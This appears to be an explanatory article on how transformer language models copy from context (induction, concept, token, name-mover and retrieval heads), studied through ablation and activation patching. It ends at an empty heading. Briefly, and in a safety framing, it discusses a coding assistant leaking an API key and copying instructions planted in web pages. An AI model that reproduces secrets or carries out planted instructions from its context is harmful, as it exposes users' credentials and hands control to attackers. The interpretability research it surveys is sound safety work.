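# How language models copy from context, and what it means for safety

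## What copying is, and the parts of a model that do it

A language model is a program that continues text, one small unit at a time. Much of what it writes already appears in its input, including names, numbers, phrases and whole lines of code. Users rely on this repetition when they ask a model to quote a document or edit a file. The same ability can lead a model to repeat a password in a reply or pass a planted instruction from one message to the next. Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside models, have traced much of this repetition to particular components.

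Suppose a coding assistant has a small project's source file and settings file in its context, and the user asks for a new module that calls a payment service. The assistant names its loop limit `max_retries`, as the source file does. It copies the service's API key (a password for programs) from the settings file directly into the code. It also starts the module with a twenty-line open-source licence header, although no file in the project has one.

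The variable name and the API key are examples of *copying from context*, which means producing a word or a meaning because it appears earlier in the context. The context is all the text a model has when it makes a prediction, including instructions, files, the output of tools and whatever the model itself has written so far. The licence header is an example of *recall from weights*, which means producing training text that the context does not contain. Thousands of public code files open with the same header, and training stored its wording in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

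Recall usually needs a cue, which blurs the line between recall and copying a little. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) collects definitions of memorization, and several of them include the cue. For instance, a string is "discoverably memorized" if a model produces it exactly when given the words that precede it in a training example. So if the user types the first line of the licence and the assistant supplies the other nineteen, those nineteen lines are still recall, because they came from the weights and the context supplied only the cue.

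Earlier text can also influence a model without the model copying any words. If the comments in the project are in French, the assistant may well comment its new module in French without repeating any of their sentences. This influence can be strong even when the earlier text has nothing to do with the task. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) describes a result by Cheng and colleagues (2024), who tested six models. A model that correctly answers who directed *The Dark Knight* might, for example, be asked again after an unrelated passage about medieval poetry. In more than 60% of such cases, the models no longer gave the answer they had learned.

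### A test: change the earlier text

We can tell copying from recall by changing the earlier text and checking whether the output changes with it. If we put a different random string in the settings file, run the assistant again, and find the new string in the module, the assistant copied it. No such change to the project's files will alter the wording of the licence header, because that wording is not in them. The variable name `max_retries` is harder to classify because it is so common in public code that the model could have produced it from its weights alone. To find out, we would have to rename it in the source file to something like `zebra_limit` and see whether the new name appears in the output.

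Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, ran this test on facts. They chose questions that a model could answer from its weights, such as which continent Elkhorn Ridge is on (Antarctica), and put a false answer in the context, such as a sentence placing it in the Americas "according to records". A model has copied if it answers "Americas" and recalled if it answers "Antarctica". They tested three small models, of one to two billion parameters. When the false sentence addressed the question directly, the models almost never gave the true answer. When the false name appeared only in a vague remark about official logs, they tended to answer from their weights. The prompt included an instruction to copy an answer from the context if there was one, so these results don't show how often a model copies unasked. They do show that one change of wording can change whether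 a model answers from the context or from its weights.

The test shows copying only if the output changes *to match* the new text, since the passage about medieval poetry also changed answers without being copied. Failure to follow the new text doesn't prove recall either. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* notes that, in earlier studies, models were less likely to follow clumsy substitutions but followed a fluent false passage 96% of the time. A model may therefore have copied the original text and still not follow an implausible replacement. The test works best with secrets, because one random key is as plausible as another and a newly generated key cannot be in the weights.

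### How common copying is

Written language often repeats itself. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, measured this in FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of web pages used to train models. About 60% of its tokens (words, parts of words or symbols) appear earlier in the same 4,000-token context. Documents return to the same people and events, replies in a conversation refer to earlier turns, and code reuses the same variables and functions.

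The figure is an upper limit on exact copying in that collection, and it is probably well above the true amount, because a comma or a "the" has almost always appeared before and models don't need to look back to produce it. Godey and Artzi also trained models with a separate part for copying, so they could measure how much each prediction relies on that part. In two of the three designs they examined, most tokens had a low copy probability.

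Much ordinary work depends on exact copying. A quotation must match its source word for word. An assistant that edits a file has to reproduce every line it was not asked to change, and code that calls a function must spell the function's name as the definition does. A summary of a report must give its figures exactly. To test this skill, Godey and Artzi hid a seven-digit "magic number" in pages of filler, asked for it at the end, and marked an answer correct if it contained the number. If the number were an API key, a correct answer would be a leak. In their ethics statement, Godey and Artzi warn that models that copy more easily may also reproduce sensitive input more faithfully.

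### Tokens, logits and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, and a few facts about transformers are enough to follow how they copy. A transformer predicts one token at a time. For every token in its vocabulary, often 50,000 or more, it computes a score called a *logit*. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

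Here z_v is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Only differences between logits affect the probabilities. If a component adds 3 to the logit of one token, the odds of that token against any other rise about twentyfold, since exp(3) is roughly 20. The program picks a token, appends it to the context and starts over. It therefore writes a long API key one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the context for the next.

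Between the input and the logits, the model keeps a list of numbers (a vector) for each position in the text. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the *residual stream* and treat it as a communication channel. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its results back in:

stream after a layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

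According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), attention mainly moves information between positions, while multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), blocks that work on one position at a time, often retrieve facts stored in the weights. This suggests a rough division, with copying in the attention and recall in the MLPs.

These additions make the model open to study. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) shows that each logit is a sum with one term for every component, if a rescaling step is treated as fixed. A component "raises" a token's logit if its term is positive and "lowers" it if its term is negative.

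### The two halves of an attention head

Attention is the work of many *attention heads* in parallel. At each position, a head picks earlier positions to read from and moves information from them into the current one. For position i, its output is:

output at i = Σ_j A_ij · (x_j W_V W_O)

In this formula, x_j is the stream at position j, where j is i or any earlier position. The numbers A_ij are the head's attention weights, which add up to one.

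The query-key part of the head sets those weights. It computes a query from the current position and a key from each position it might read, and the better a key matches the query, the more attention that position gets. The output-value part, W_V W_O, determines what the head writes into the stream once it has read a position. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head reads is separate from what it writes.

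"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" gives an example from very small models, with a single layer of attention heads and no MLPs. Suppose a head helps to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its query-key part makes "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and its output-value part makes "mind" and "bay" more likely whenever the head attends to "keep". The head must then also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely, because neither part depends on all three words.

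A head copies when its output-value part raises the logit of the very token it reads. Say the assistant has just written `api_key =`. If the query-key part of such a head points to the first token of the secret in the settings file, that token becomes more likely to come next. The best-known copying heads are induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the logit of whatever followed it. In a head of this simple kind, the output-value part treats a secret exactly as it treats a variable name. Any difference has to come from where the head reads. (In deeper models the stream at a position holds more than the token itself, so a head there could in principle be more discriminating.)

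Heads like this seem to form easily, even in models with only one layer. In one such model, Elhage and colleagues counted 10 of 12 heads as doing a significant amount of copying. They based this count on the eigenvalues of the table that links each token a head can read to its effect on every logit. A positive eigenvalue marks a combination of tokens that raises its own logits. They consider this measure imperfect because a table with only positive eigenvalues can still make some tokens lower their own logits. In somewhat larger models, they also saw heads that carry over the gender, number or tense of nearby words. It is hard to deny that these heads copy something, even though no single token recurs.

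### Removing a part, or swapping its activity

A head may read a secret without affecting the output, so researchers intervene on the head to find out what it contributes. One such intervention, *ablation*, sets a component's output to zero, or to its average over many texts, to see what the model can no longer do. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes an invented circuit that continues "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head carries "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that responds to the two together raises the logit of "Prize". Setting the head's output to zero leaves the neuron with only "Peace" as input, so the logit of "Prize" drops.

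Ablation is imprecise because it removes everything a component was carrying. *Activation patching* instead replaces a component's activity in one run with its activity from another. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the model reads "The Louvre is in" and the researcher saves one component's activity. The researcher then substitutes that activity when the model reads "The Colosseum is in". If "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome", the component carries information about the landmark. Whatever the two sentences share, such as being in English and being about a location, stays the same. To study copying, one would use two runs that differ only in the secret, which applies the change-the-text test to a single part of the model.

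Putting activity from an altered run into the normal one tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, and the reverse swap tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. Both tests can mislead because models contain backup components. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which other components made up for about 0.7 of what an ablated one had contributed, so the ablation revealed only 0.3 of its real effect. Similarly, if someone tries to stop a leak by switching off the head that copies the key, another head may copy it instead. Barez and colleagues estimate that an identified circuit typically explains 60–80% of a behaviour's variance.

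### Three questions about copying

Getting the assistant to reuse variable names without copying API keys raises three questions. Can researchers measure how much a model copies? Can they find the components responsible? Can they reduce harmful copying without reducing the copying users need?

Early signs suggest that the last two will be difficult. On location, *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports that Yu and colleagues (2023) found some heads that promote the answer in the context and others that promote the memorized one. Li and colleagues (2025) then found that such heads can switch roles when the conflict between the two answers changes slightly, so adjusting a single head may not steer a model reliably.

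Farahani and colleagues also shifted their models between copying and recall by adding a vector to the models' internal activity. Shifting them towards copying was easy and worked at several places in the input. Shifting them back towards recall took a vector ten times as strong, worked only at the tokens of the false answer, and made the models' text much less fluent.

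## Induction heads: finding an earlier match and copying what followed

An induction head cannot copy on its own. It depends on a mark that another attention head leaves in an earlier layer, and researchers call the two heads together the induction circuit. Suppose a context contains the tokens A B, then some other text, and then A again. The circuit makes B more likely to come next, in three steps:

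1. In an earlier layer, a *previous-token head* attends from each position to the one just before it and copies what it reads there. At B, it writes a mark into the residual stream that means "the token before this one is A".
2. In a later layer, the induction head computes a query at the second A. The query stands for "preceded by A", and the head compares it with the keys of all earlier positions. The keys come from the marks, so the key at B matches and B gets most of the attention.
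3. The output-value part of the induction head raises the logit of the token it has read, which is B.

The matching depends only on what came before B. Which token B is matters only in the last step, when the head copies it.

Suppose the API key in the coding assistant's settings file consists of the tokens `T9`, `xK` and `4w`. Once the assistant has written `T9` in the new module, the circuit finds the earlier `T9` and raises the logit of `xK`. After `xK` it raises the logit of `4w`, and it can continue this way through a key of any length. The circuit works well on random fragments like `T9` because they probably occur nowhere else in the project, which leaves only one match.

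The start of the key is harder to copy because the current token there is `=`, which appears on nearly every line of a settings file. A head that matches a single token would divide its attention among all the values in the file. However, some induction heads can match more than one token, as Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) explain in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. In the small model where Elhage and colleagues first described the circuit, two of the induction heads also drew on a head that attends to the last several tokens. An induction head of this kind could match `api_key =` as a whole.

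### Why the circuit needs two layers

An attention score depends only on the stream at the head's current position and at the position it might read. In the first layer, the stream at B holds the token B and perhaps its position, but nothing about the token before it. A first-layer head therefore can't tell a B that followed A from a B that followed something else. Another head has to bring information about the previous token to B first. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) cites a proof by Sanford and colleagues (2024) that a single layer could do the task only with an exponentially wider stream.

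Olsson and colleagues also report signs of a different circuit in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. GPT-2 adds a vector to the stream at each position, encoding its number. A head in an earlier layer attends from the second A to the first and copies the first A's position, say 40, to the second. The induction head shifts this number forward by one and attends to position 41, which holds B. Olsson and colleagues call this "pointer arithmetic". Like the circuit with the previous-token head, this one takes two layers, but its earlier head copies information to the second A instead of to B.

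Pointer arithmetic works only if the residual stream contains position information. Many later models use rotary embeddings, which apply positions inside the attention calculation instead of adding them to the stream. In models where both circuits are possible, removing the previous-token heads should disable the circuit that relies on them and leave pointer arithmetic working.

### How a long context weakens the match

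The attention weights come from scores, through the same softmax function that turns logits into probabilities. Suppose the matching position scores s and n other positions all score 0. The match then gets this share of the attention:

share = exp(s) / (exp(s) + n)

When the match's score s is 8, exp(s) is about 2,981. Against 99 other positions, the match gets 2,981 / 3,080 of the attention, or about 97%. Against 9,999 others, it gets only about 23%. The match still has by far the highest score, but each irrelevant position gets a little attention, and together they now get most of it.

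| Other positions | Share of a match that scores 8 | Score needed for a 97% share |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 97% | 8.0 |
| 9,999 | 23% | 12.6 |
| 999,999 | 0.3% | 17.2 |

Suppose the head would add 3 to B's logit if all its attention were on B. With 97% of the attention it adds 2.9, which makes the odds of B about eighteen times higher. With 23% it adds 0.7, which only doubles them. These figures ignore whatever the head writes from other positions. Copying should therefore become less reliable as the context grows, unless the same text appears in it several times. If the key appears three times among 10,000 positions, the three matches together get 47% of the attention. This could easily happen when a coding agent prints the same settings file repeatedly.

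Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that attention to each position must weaken as the text grows. In a transformer with fixed weights and a finite vocabulary, attention scores can't exceed certain limits, so every position's share of attention shrinks towards zero. They also trained a small model with one attention head to pick out the largest of up to 16 items. The head attended sharply to the right item at those sizes, but its attention spread out as they kept doubling the number of items.

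Some heads can avoid these limits until the context is much longer, though, because the gaps between their scores can be much larger than 8. Veličković and colleagues ran two of Google's Gemma models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens and measured the gap between each head's highest and lowest score. The average was just under 6 in both models. With a gap of 5.7, a position can get at most about 7% of the attention in a file of that length. But the largest gaps were 14.8 in the smaller model and 32.7 in the larger one. A gap of 14.8 can give one position over 99% of the attention among 4,000 tokens, and still up to 72% among a million. These figures cover all the heads, so we don't know how sharp the induction heads were.

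Training can widen the gap by enlarging the query and key weights. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) derives that the gap has to grow only with the logarithm of the length, so each tenfold increase in length requires about 2.3 more. Designers can also sharpen attention by lowering the *temperature*, a number that divides all the scores before softmax. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) tested this on a card-matching task. The best temperature for 8 cards failed at 48 cards and above, while one that fell as the logarithm of the number of competing pairs grew worked at every size up to 364 cards. Lowering the temperature doesn't help if a wrong item has the highest score. In another test with sets of 4,096 items, one model's weights gave the right answer for only 36.3% of the sets, even with all the attention on the top-scoring item.

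Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found the same dilution in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* They trained a model of 0.6 billion parameters to read a collection of documents and output the code number of the one that answers a question. As the collection grew to 10,000 documents, or about a million tokens, the right document's share of one layer's attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01. This was far more than the 256 documents at a time used in training. Individual heads still ranked the right document first more often than the model output its number. When the researchers scaled the attention scores with the logarithm of the collection's size and let fewer documents take part in the middle layers, accuracy on one test rose from 0.2% to 20%.

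A long context therefore protects a secret poorly. It makes accidental copying less likely, but some heads may still find the key, and sharper attention would probably help the model copy it.

### The evidence from 2021 and 2022

Elhage and colleagues worked out the circuit in 2021, in a model with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. One head in the first layer attended mainly to the previous token, and several heads in the second layer used its output in their keys. To check that these second-layer heads matched and copied, they gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The usual statistics of language can't predict such a sequence, but the heads still attended to the token that had followed the current one in the earlier copy. When there was no match, the heads attended to the first token of the text and had almost no effect.

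Olsson and colleagues then looked for such heads in 34 models, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. To track how much earlier text improved each model's predictions, they compared the model's loss, a measure of prediction error, at the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage. They called the difference *in-context learning*, although the term more often means doing a task from examples or information in the context.

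Early in training, the loss at the 500th token was less than 0.15 nats below the loss at the 50th. (A nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms.) Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the difference jumped to roughly 0.4 nats, where it stayed. This means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the passage as early on. Induction heads appeared in the same window, and the overall training loss, which otherwise fell smoothly, showed a visible bump. None of this happened in models with a single layer.

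After the jump, a model was much better at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", which occurs several times in the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*. It was worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley" both times before, and an induction head predicts that the earlier continuation will repeat.

The heads and the improvement appeared together, but this doesn't prove that one caused the other. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that each key became an adjustable mix of a position's own key and the previous position's key. This gives a single layer the information that a previous-token head would otherwise have to supply. With this change, one-layer models did show the improvement, and two-layer models showed it earlier than usual.

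Olsson and colleagues also removed heads one at a time, in more than 50,000 ablations. In small models without MLPs, almost all of the gain from earlier text seemed to come from induction heads. In small models with MLPs, removing induction heads clearly reduced the gain, but the evidence that these heads supplied most of it was weaker. The team ran no ablations on the full-scale models, where the evidence was mainly correlational. They proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in models of every size, but this remains disputed. The evidence for plain copying is more direct, because even in the 13-billion-parameter model they found a head that repeated whole sentences by attending to the earlier copy.

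### How the heads form

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) examined why the circuit forms. They gave two-layer models a list of labelled items followed by a repeat of one item, and trained them to give that item's label. For a simplified version of the model, they proved that training can change the weights in only 19 independent ways. In experiments, only three of these mattered, one each for the previous-token step, the matching and the output.

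With further simplifying assumptions, they proved that the three parts develop in the reverse of the order in which the finished circuit uses them. The output develops first. Before training, both layers average everything they read, and this average contains a little of the right label, so learning to output it improves the model's predictions. Attending to the right label then improves them further, so the matching develops next. The matching can start to develop before the previous-token step does because even an untrained first layer carries a faint trace of each item to the label after it. The previous-token step develops last, and it does so quickly because the rest of the circuit is already in place.

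The time this takes grows with the square of the number of pairs in the list, so a list twice as long takes about four times as long to learn. Aoyama and colleagues found what looks like the opposite in models trained on ordinary web text:

updates until the heads appear = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

Here B is the number of texts in each training batch and C is the context length in tokens. Doubling the context length cuts the number of updates by about a third. The formula has no term for model size, yet it closely predicted when the heads appeared in models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters.

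Aoyama and colleagues discuss a similar conflict with another recall task, and their explanation seems to fit here too. A longer context makes the right match harder to find, but in ordinary text it also gives the model more tokens per update and more repeated word pairs to learn from. An artificial list of pairs isolates the difficulty of finding the right match.

Aoyama and colleagues also generated training text in which they varied how often a token reappeared and how often the same token followed it again. Induction heads formed only when copying what followed last time was right often enough. When repeats made up 10% of the tokens, induction heads formed if the same token followed at least 30% of the time, but not if it followed only 10% or 20% of the time. When the same token followed only 10% of the time, they never formed, however often tokens reappeared.

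In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) traced induction heads to individual training texts in four open Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. They used influence functions, which estimate how much a training example changes a chosen quantity, in this case how much a head raises the logit of the token it should copy. The most influential texts were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX, code, database rows and strings like `AczgAczgAczg`. One was a file of colour settings in which long encoded strings recur almost unchanged. To predict such a string the second time, a model has to copy seemingly arbitrary characters, much as it would with an API key.

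Chen and colleagues retrained the models with small changes to the data. Removing the most influential texts, at most 10% of the total, made the induction heads appear later, and duplicating those texts made them appear sooner. Removing or duplicating random texts had little effect. But the heads ended up about equally strong either way, and in one test they kept developing even when 95% of the samples in a stretch of training had no effect on the weights. Leaving repetitive files out of the training data would therefore probably slow the heads down without preventing them.

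In the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, the changes to the data shifted the heads' induction scores (a measure of how strongly they attend to the right match) by at most about 0.1, mostly in the same direction, and every head kept its role. In the largest, with 160 million parameters, some heads became much weaker and others stronger. One head's score fell by 0.26, and it stopped working as an induction head. Chen and colleagues suggest that the role can move between redundant heads in larger models, but they leave the question open. If they are right, a list of copying heads made at one point in training may be out of date later.

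### Nothing in the circuit checks the content

Induction heads match and copy text without checking whether it is secret, harmful or under a licence. Olsson and colleagues write that the rule "applies regardless of what A and B are", although they add that some heads may specialize in certain kinds of token. An induction head can therefore match an instruction planted in a web page, a function with a security hole, or code whose licence forbids reuse, just as it can match a variable name that the user wants to keep.

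Researchers identify induction heads by showing the model a random sequence twice and checking whether a head promotes the right tokens the second time. An API key is also a random sequence, so a head that passes this test is well suited to copying one. The model may still not write the key, because an induction head only adds to some logits, and other components can lower them. But any check on what kind of text is being copied has to come from those other components or from outside the model.

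## Copying exact tokens and copying meanings

A model can repeat an API key by copying one token at a time, but it can't translate that way. Suppose the context contains the French phrase "pommes de terre" and the model has to write "potatoes". The French is about four tokens and the English is two, and they have no tokens in common. An attention head that only raises the logit of the token it attends to can't produce the English word.

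Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found that models also have heads that copy the meaning of a whole word or name. They call these *concept induction heads* and use *token induction heads* for the ones that copy exact tokens.

Token heads and concept heads attend to different parts of a word. Suppose the model splits "windowpane" into the tokens `window`, `p` and `ane`. A sentence containing "the windowpane" appears twice, and the model has just written the second "the". The token heads attend to `window` in the first copy, because it is the next token to write, while the concept heads attend to `ane`, the last token of the next word. Earlier research had found that models tend to store a word's meaning at its last token, where they have processed the whole word.

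Feucht and colleagues took the idea of two routes from the psychology of reading. People can read a word by sounding out its letters or by recognizing it whole. A patient in the 1960s whose brain injury had damaged the letter route read CANARY as "parrot" and COLLEGE as "school". If the analogy holds, a model without its token heads should make the same kind of mistake, keeping the meaning but changing the words.

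### Scoring the heads

To find the heads, Feucht and colleagues used activation patching. Their normal prompt contained random tokens, a name such as "Paul Chambers", and then the same random tokens again, so a model could predict the name's second appearance by copying. In a corrupted prompt, they replaced the first half with other random tokens, so there was nothing useful to copy. They then took a single head's output at the last random token in the normal run, put it into the corrupted run at the same position, and measured how much more likely the right continuation became.

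For concept heads, they measured the probability of the name's second token, c₂:

concept copying score = average over names of [P(c₂) with the patch − P(c₂) without it]

They chose the second token because the patch goes in just before the first, which the prompt already supplies. A head that carried only the first token would not help the model predict the second. If the patch makes c₂ more likely, the head has probably carried something about the whole name.

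For token heads, they put a string of random tokens in place of the name and measured the probability of its first token, r₁:

token copying score = average over random strings of [P(r₁) with the patch − P(r₁) without it]

They scored every head in four open models: Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b. Few heads ranked near the top on both scores. Across all heads, the two scores were negatively correlated in three of the models and uncorrelated in Llama-3-8b. The concept heads were mostly in the early-to-middle layers, while the token heads were more scattered and more often in late layers.

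The separation isn't complete, because every model had a few heads that seemed to copy both exact tokens and meanings. The highest-ranked heads overlapped more in OLMo and Pythia than in the two Llama models, though the third-strongest token head in Llama-2-7b also attended to the ends of words. Some heads may copy whatever comes next, whether it is a token or a word.

Feucht and colleagues also tested whether the concept heads just copy several tokens at once, regardless of meaning. They measured how much each head raised the probability of the *second* random token. In every model, the largest such effect was at most a third of the largest effect for names.

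All these effects are tiny, however. The strongest concept head in Llama-2-7b raised the probability of c₂ by only 0.0011, and the next strongest had about a tenth of that effect. The scores are good enough to rank the heads, but the evidence for two routes comes mainly from removing whole groups of heads.

### What models lose without each set of heads

For the ablations, Feucht and colleagues gave the models a numbered list of ten words and then a second list, in which the model had to supply the last item. The second list could be a translation into English, a list of synonyms or antonyms, the same words in capitals, or an exact copy. One version used nonsense items made of random tokens. They replaced the outputs of the top-ranked heads with their averages over ordinary text, and counted an answer as correct if its first token was right. Llama-2-7b gave the clearest results:

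| Task | Without token heads | Without concept heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense tokens | Fails | Little change |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |
| Putting English words in capitals | Little change | Little change |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Little change | Large drop |

The failure on nonsense tokens is the least surprising of these results, because the token score selects heads by their effect on random tokens. The same ablation left translation intact, which is more informative. The drop in translation without concept heads is also informative, because the concept score doesn't involve translation. The model can copy English words with either set of heads, so it could still copy them after losing one.

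The results were less clear in the other models. In Llama-3-8b, putting words in capitals seemed to depend on both sets of heads. In OLMo-2-7b, removing concept heads also damaged the copying of nonsense tokens. Pythia-6.9b fits the theory worst, because removing its token heads also damaged its performance on translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues write that they have no good explanation for this. They suggest that the two routes may still be partly fused in Pythia, which was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the others. OLMo's training history weakly supports this, since some of its top concept heads scored highly as token heads before they became concept heads. Pythia's training history shows no such clear pattern.

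Feucht and colleagues also asked models to copy a whole sentence from Nabokov's *Pale Fire* after removing the top 32 token heads. The intact Llama-2-7b copied it exactly. Without the 32 heads, about 3% of the total, the model changed "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines", left out a phrase and put the rest in a different order, but the sentence still meant nearly the same thing.

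Feucht and colleagues did the same with a short Python loop that builds a list from every second item of another list. Llama-3-8b, without its top 32 token heads, rewrote the loop as a list comprehension, a one-line way to build the same list. They report that it was the only model whose rewritten code was equivalent to the original. Llama-2-7b also wrote a list comprehension, but its version treats the input as a list of lists and uses an undefined variable.

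These are single samples, and other samples were worse. When the task was to copy a plain list of English words, Llama-3-8b dropped the numbering, Llama-2-7b wrote sentences that used some of the words, and OLMo and Pythia copied none of them. These failures are consistent with the table, where a model had to produce only the first token of one more item in a list already under way. Copying a word by its meaning seems to be much easier than reproducing a whole document that way.

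### Concept heads carry meaning across languages

If concept heads copy meanings, their output should work in any language the model knows. Feucht and colleagues tested this by taking the outputs of the top concept heads while Llama-2-7b translated a word, such as "child", from Spanish to Italian. They then inserted these outputs into the model as it translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model often wrote the Chinese word for "child" instead. This worked best with the top 80 heads.

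Another group of heads, *function vector heads*, carries information about the task. When Feucht and colleagues moved the outputs of these heads from a French–English prompt to a German–Russian one, the model kept the German word's meaning but wrote it in English. Removing either group damages translation. The groups partly overlap, since the strongest concept head in each Llama model was also its strongest function vector head.

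In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) added up the output-value matrices of the top 80 concept heads in Llama-2-7b and applied the sum to the model's internal vectors for single words. They then tested the resulting vectors on analogies such as Athens − Greece + China, which should give a vector close to the one for Beijing. Accuracy on such tasks was 80%, against 47% with the model's unprocessed vectors. The same sum for token heads worked better on spelling and grammar, such as coding − code + dance = dancing. A word's internal vector holds both its meaning and its written form, and each set of heads mostly passes on one of the two.

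### Name-mover heads and retrieval heads

Researchers have named other copying heads after the task where they found them. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, a model with 144 attention heads, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. At the end of the sentence, three *name-mover heads* attend mostly to "Mary" and raise its logit. Wang and colleagues checked that these heads copy names in general by passing the model's internal vectors for other names through the heads' output-value parts. The input name was among the five tokens with the highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

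An induction head finds the token to copy by matching the text before it, so it could not find "Mary" here, because nothing before "Mary" matches the end of the sentence. The name movers depend on other heads to rule out "John". Some of these are induction heads. In this sentence they help signal that "John" is repeated, and they do not copy anything into the output. A head can therefore pass every test for an induction head and still have a different function in a particular prompt.

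Name movers suggest how a model might begin to copy a secret. The start of the key is hard for a simple induction head to copy because the `=` before it has so many matches. A head that chooses what to copy by its role in the text could supply the first token, and induction heads could then copy the rest. This is speculation, since Wang and colleagues studied only names. They also found backup name movers that start copying the name when the regular ones are missing.

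For long texts, the best-known copying heads are *retrieval heads*. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, hid a sentence, the "needle", in up to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text and asked a question that it answers. They scored each head by how much of the needle it copied:

retrieval score = needle tokens the head copied / all tokens in the needle

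A head counts as copying a token if it attends most to that token in the needle when the model writes it. If the needle has ten tokens and this happens for nine of them, the head scores 0.9. Only about 3–6% of heads in each model scored above 0.1, and they were mostly the same heads before and after fine-tuning.

When Wu and colleagues masked about 50 of the top retrieval heads, every model's score on the needle test fell below 50 out of 100. Masking random other heads lowered scores much less. In one test, the needle (the sentence the model had to retrieve) said that the best way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. With some heads masked, the model's answer included the sandwich but not the park. With more masked, it made up a fluent answer, such as going to the beach. Masking hardly affected answers that the model gave directly from its weights,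 which supports the distinction between copying from context and recalling from weights.

The retrieval score measures what a head does in one kind of task, so it doesn't identify a third route alongside the token and concept heads. A token induction head can also be a retrieval head if it copies part of the needle, but the two groups "need not coincide", according to *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026).

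The set of retrieval heads also changes from one token to the next. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* that about 13 heads in Llama-3.1-8B were copying at any one step, but 238 of its 1,024 heads did so at some point. Masking the heads that were copying at each step hurt the model's performance much more than masking an equal number from a fixed list of top retrieval heads. This comparison favours the changing set, because Lin and colleagues chose those heads after seeing which ones pointed to the token the model was about to write. Even so, anyone who tries to stop a leak by removing a fixed list of heads will probably miss some that matter.

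In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) found that exact words also matter for *finding* a distant passage. He planted an item in a long document, along with three decoys in the same format. When the question used the item's own keyword, models answered correctly about nine times out of ten, even when the item was 32,000 or 128,000 tokens back. When the question only described the item, such as by asking about "the pet" when the passage said "the cat", they did equally well at a distance of a thousand tokens but answered correctly at most 16% of the time at the longer distances.

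Oskin traced most of this long-distance reading to a few heads in the middle layers that copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. He identifies them as the retrieval heads that Wu and colleagues found, but only from their behaviour, since he didn't remove any of them. When the current word has several earlier occurrences, these heads often copy from one in the same scene or about the same person, which isn't always the one whose preceding words match best. Meaning may therefore help determine the source even when a head copies an exact word.

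### When late layers can copy a name by themselves

*Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) gives separate evidence that models copy exact words and meanings in different ways. He, Liu and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B, a model with 36 layers, short prompts that state a name and then ask for it. They allowed only a run of 8, 10 or 12 consecutive layers to read the name. The model never produced the name when the run was in the first half of its layers, but often did when the run was in the second half, and the best runs of 12 layers came close to the model's normal performance. Two groups of layers did most of the copying, one around layer 20 and one near the end. These layers come later than the concept heads that Feucht and colleagues found in the Llama models, although the models and the tasks differ.

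However, the late layers also rely on the surrounding words. He and colleagues stopped all the other words in the prompt from attending to the name, but let the position that produces the answer attend to it directly. Almost half the time, the model then identified the right person but used different tokens from those in the prompt. It answered "George" for "Orwell", or "J. R. R. Tolkien" where the prompt had only "Tolkien".

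In two of the five prompt templates, the model often gave a completely wrong answer, such as "Mouse" for "Nobel" in a list that also contained a mouse. In those prompts, the late layers paid much less attention to the name. When He and colleagues restored this attention to its normal level, almost all the answers referred to the right person again. Letting the surrounding words attend to the name in just two layers, such as layers 5 and 6, also helped a great deal in these two templates.

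The surrounding words seem to direct the later copying of the name, but they generally don't store it. When He et al. blocked the answer position from attending to the name, leaving it only the surrounding words, nearly every answer was wrong. So a complete account of how a model copies a secret may have to include early attention at positions that never hold the secret.

### A prediction about random keys

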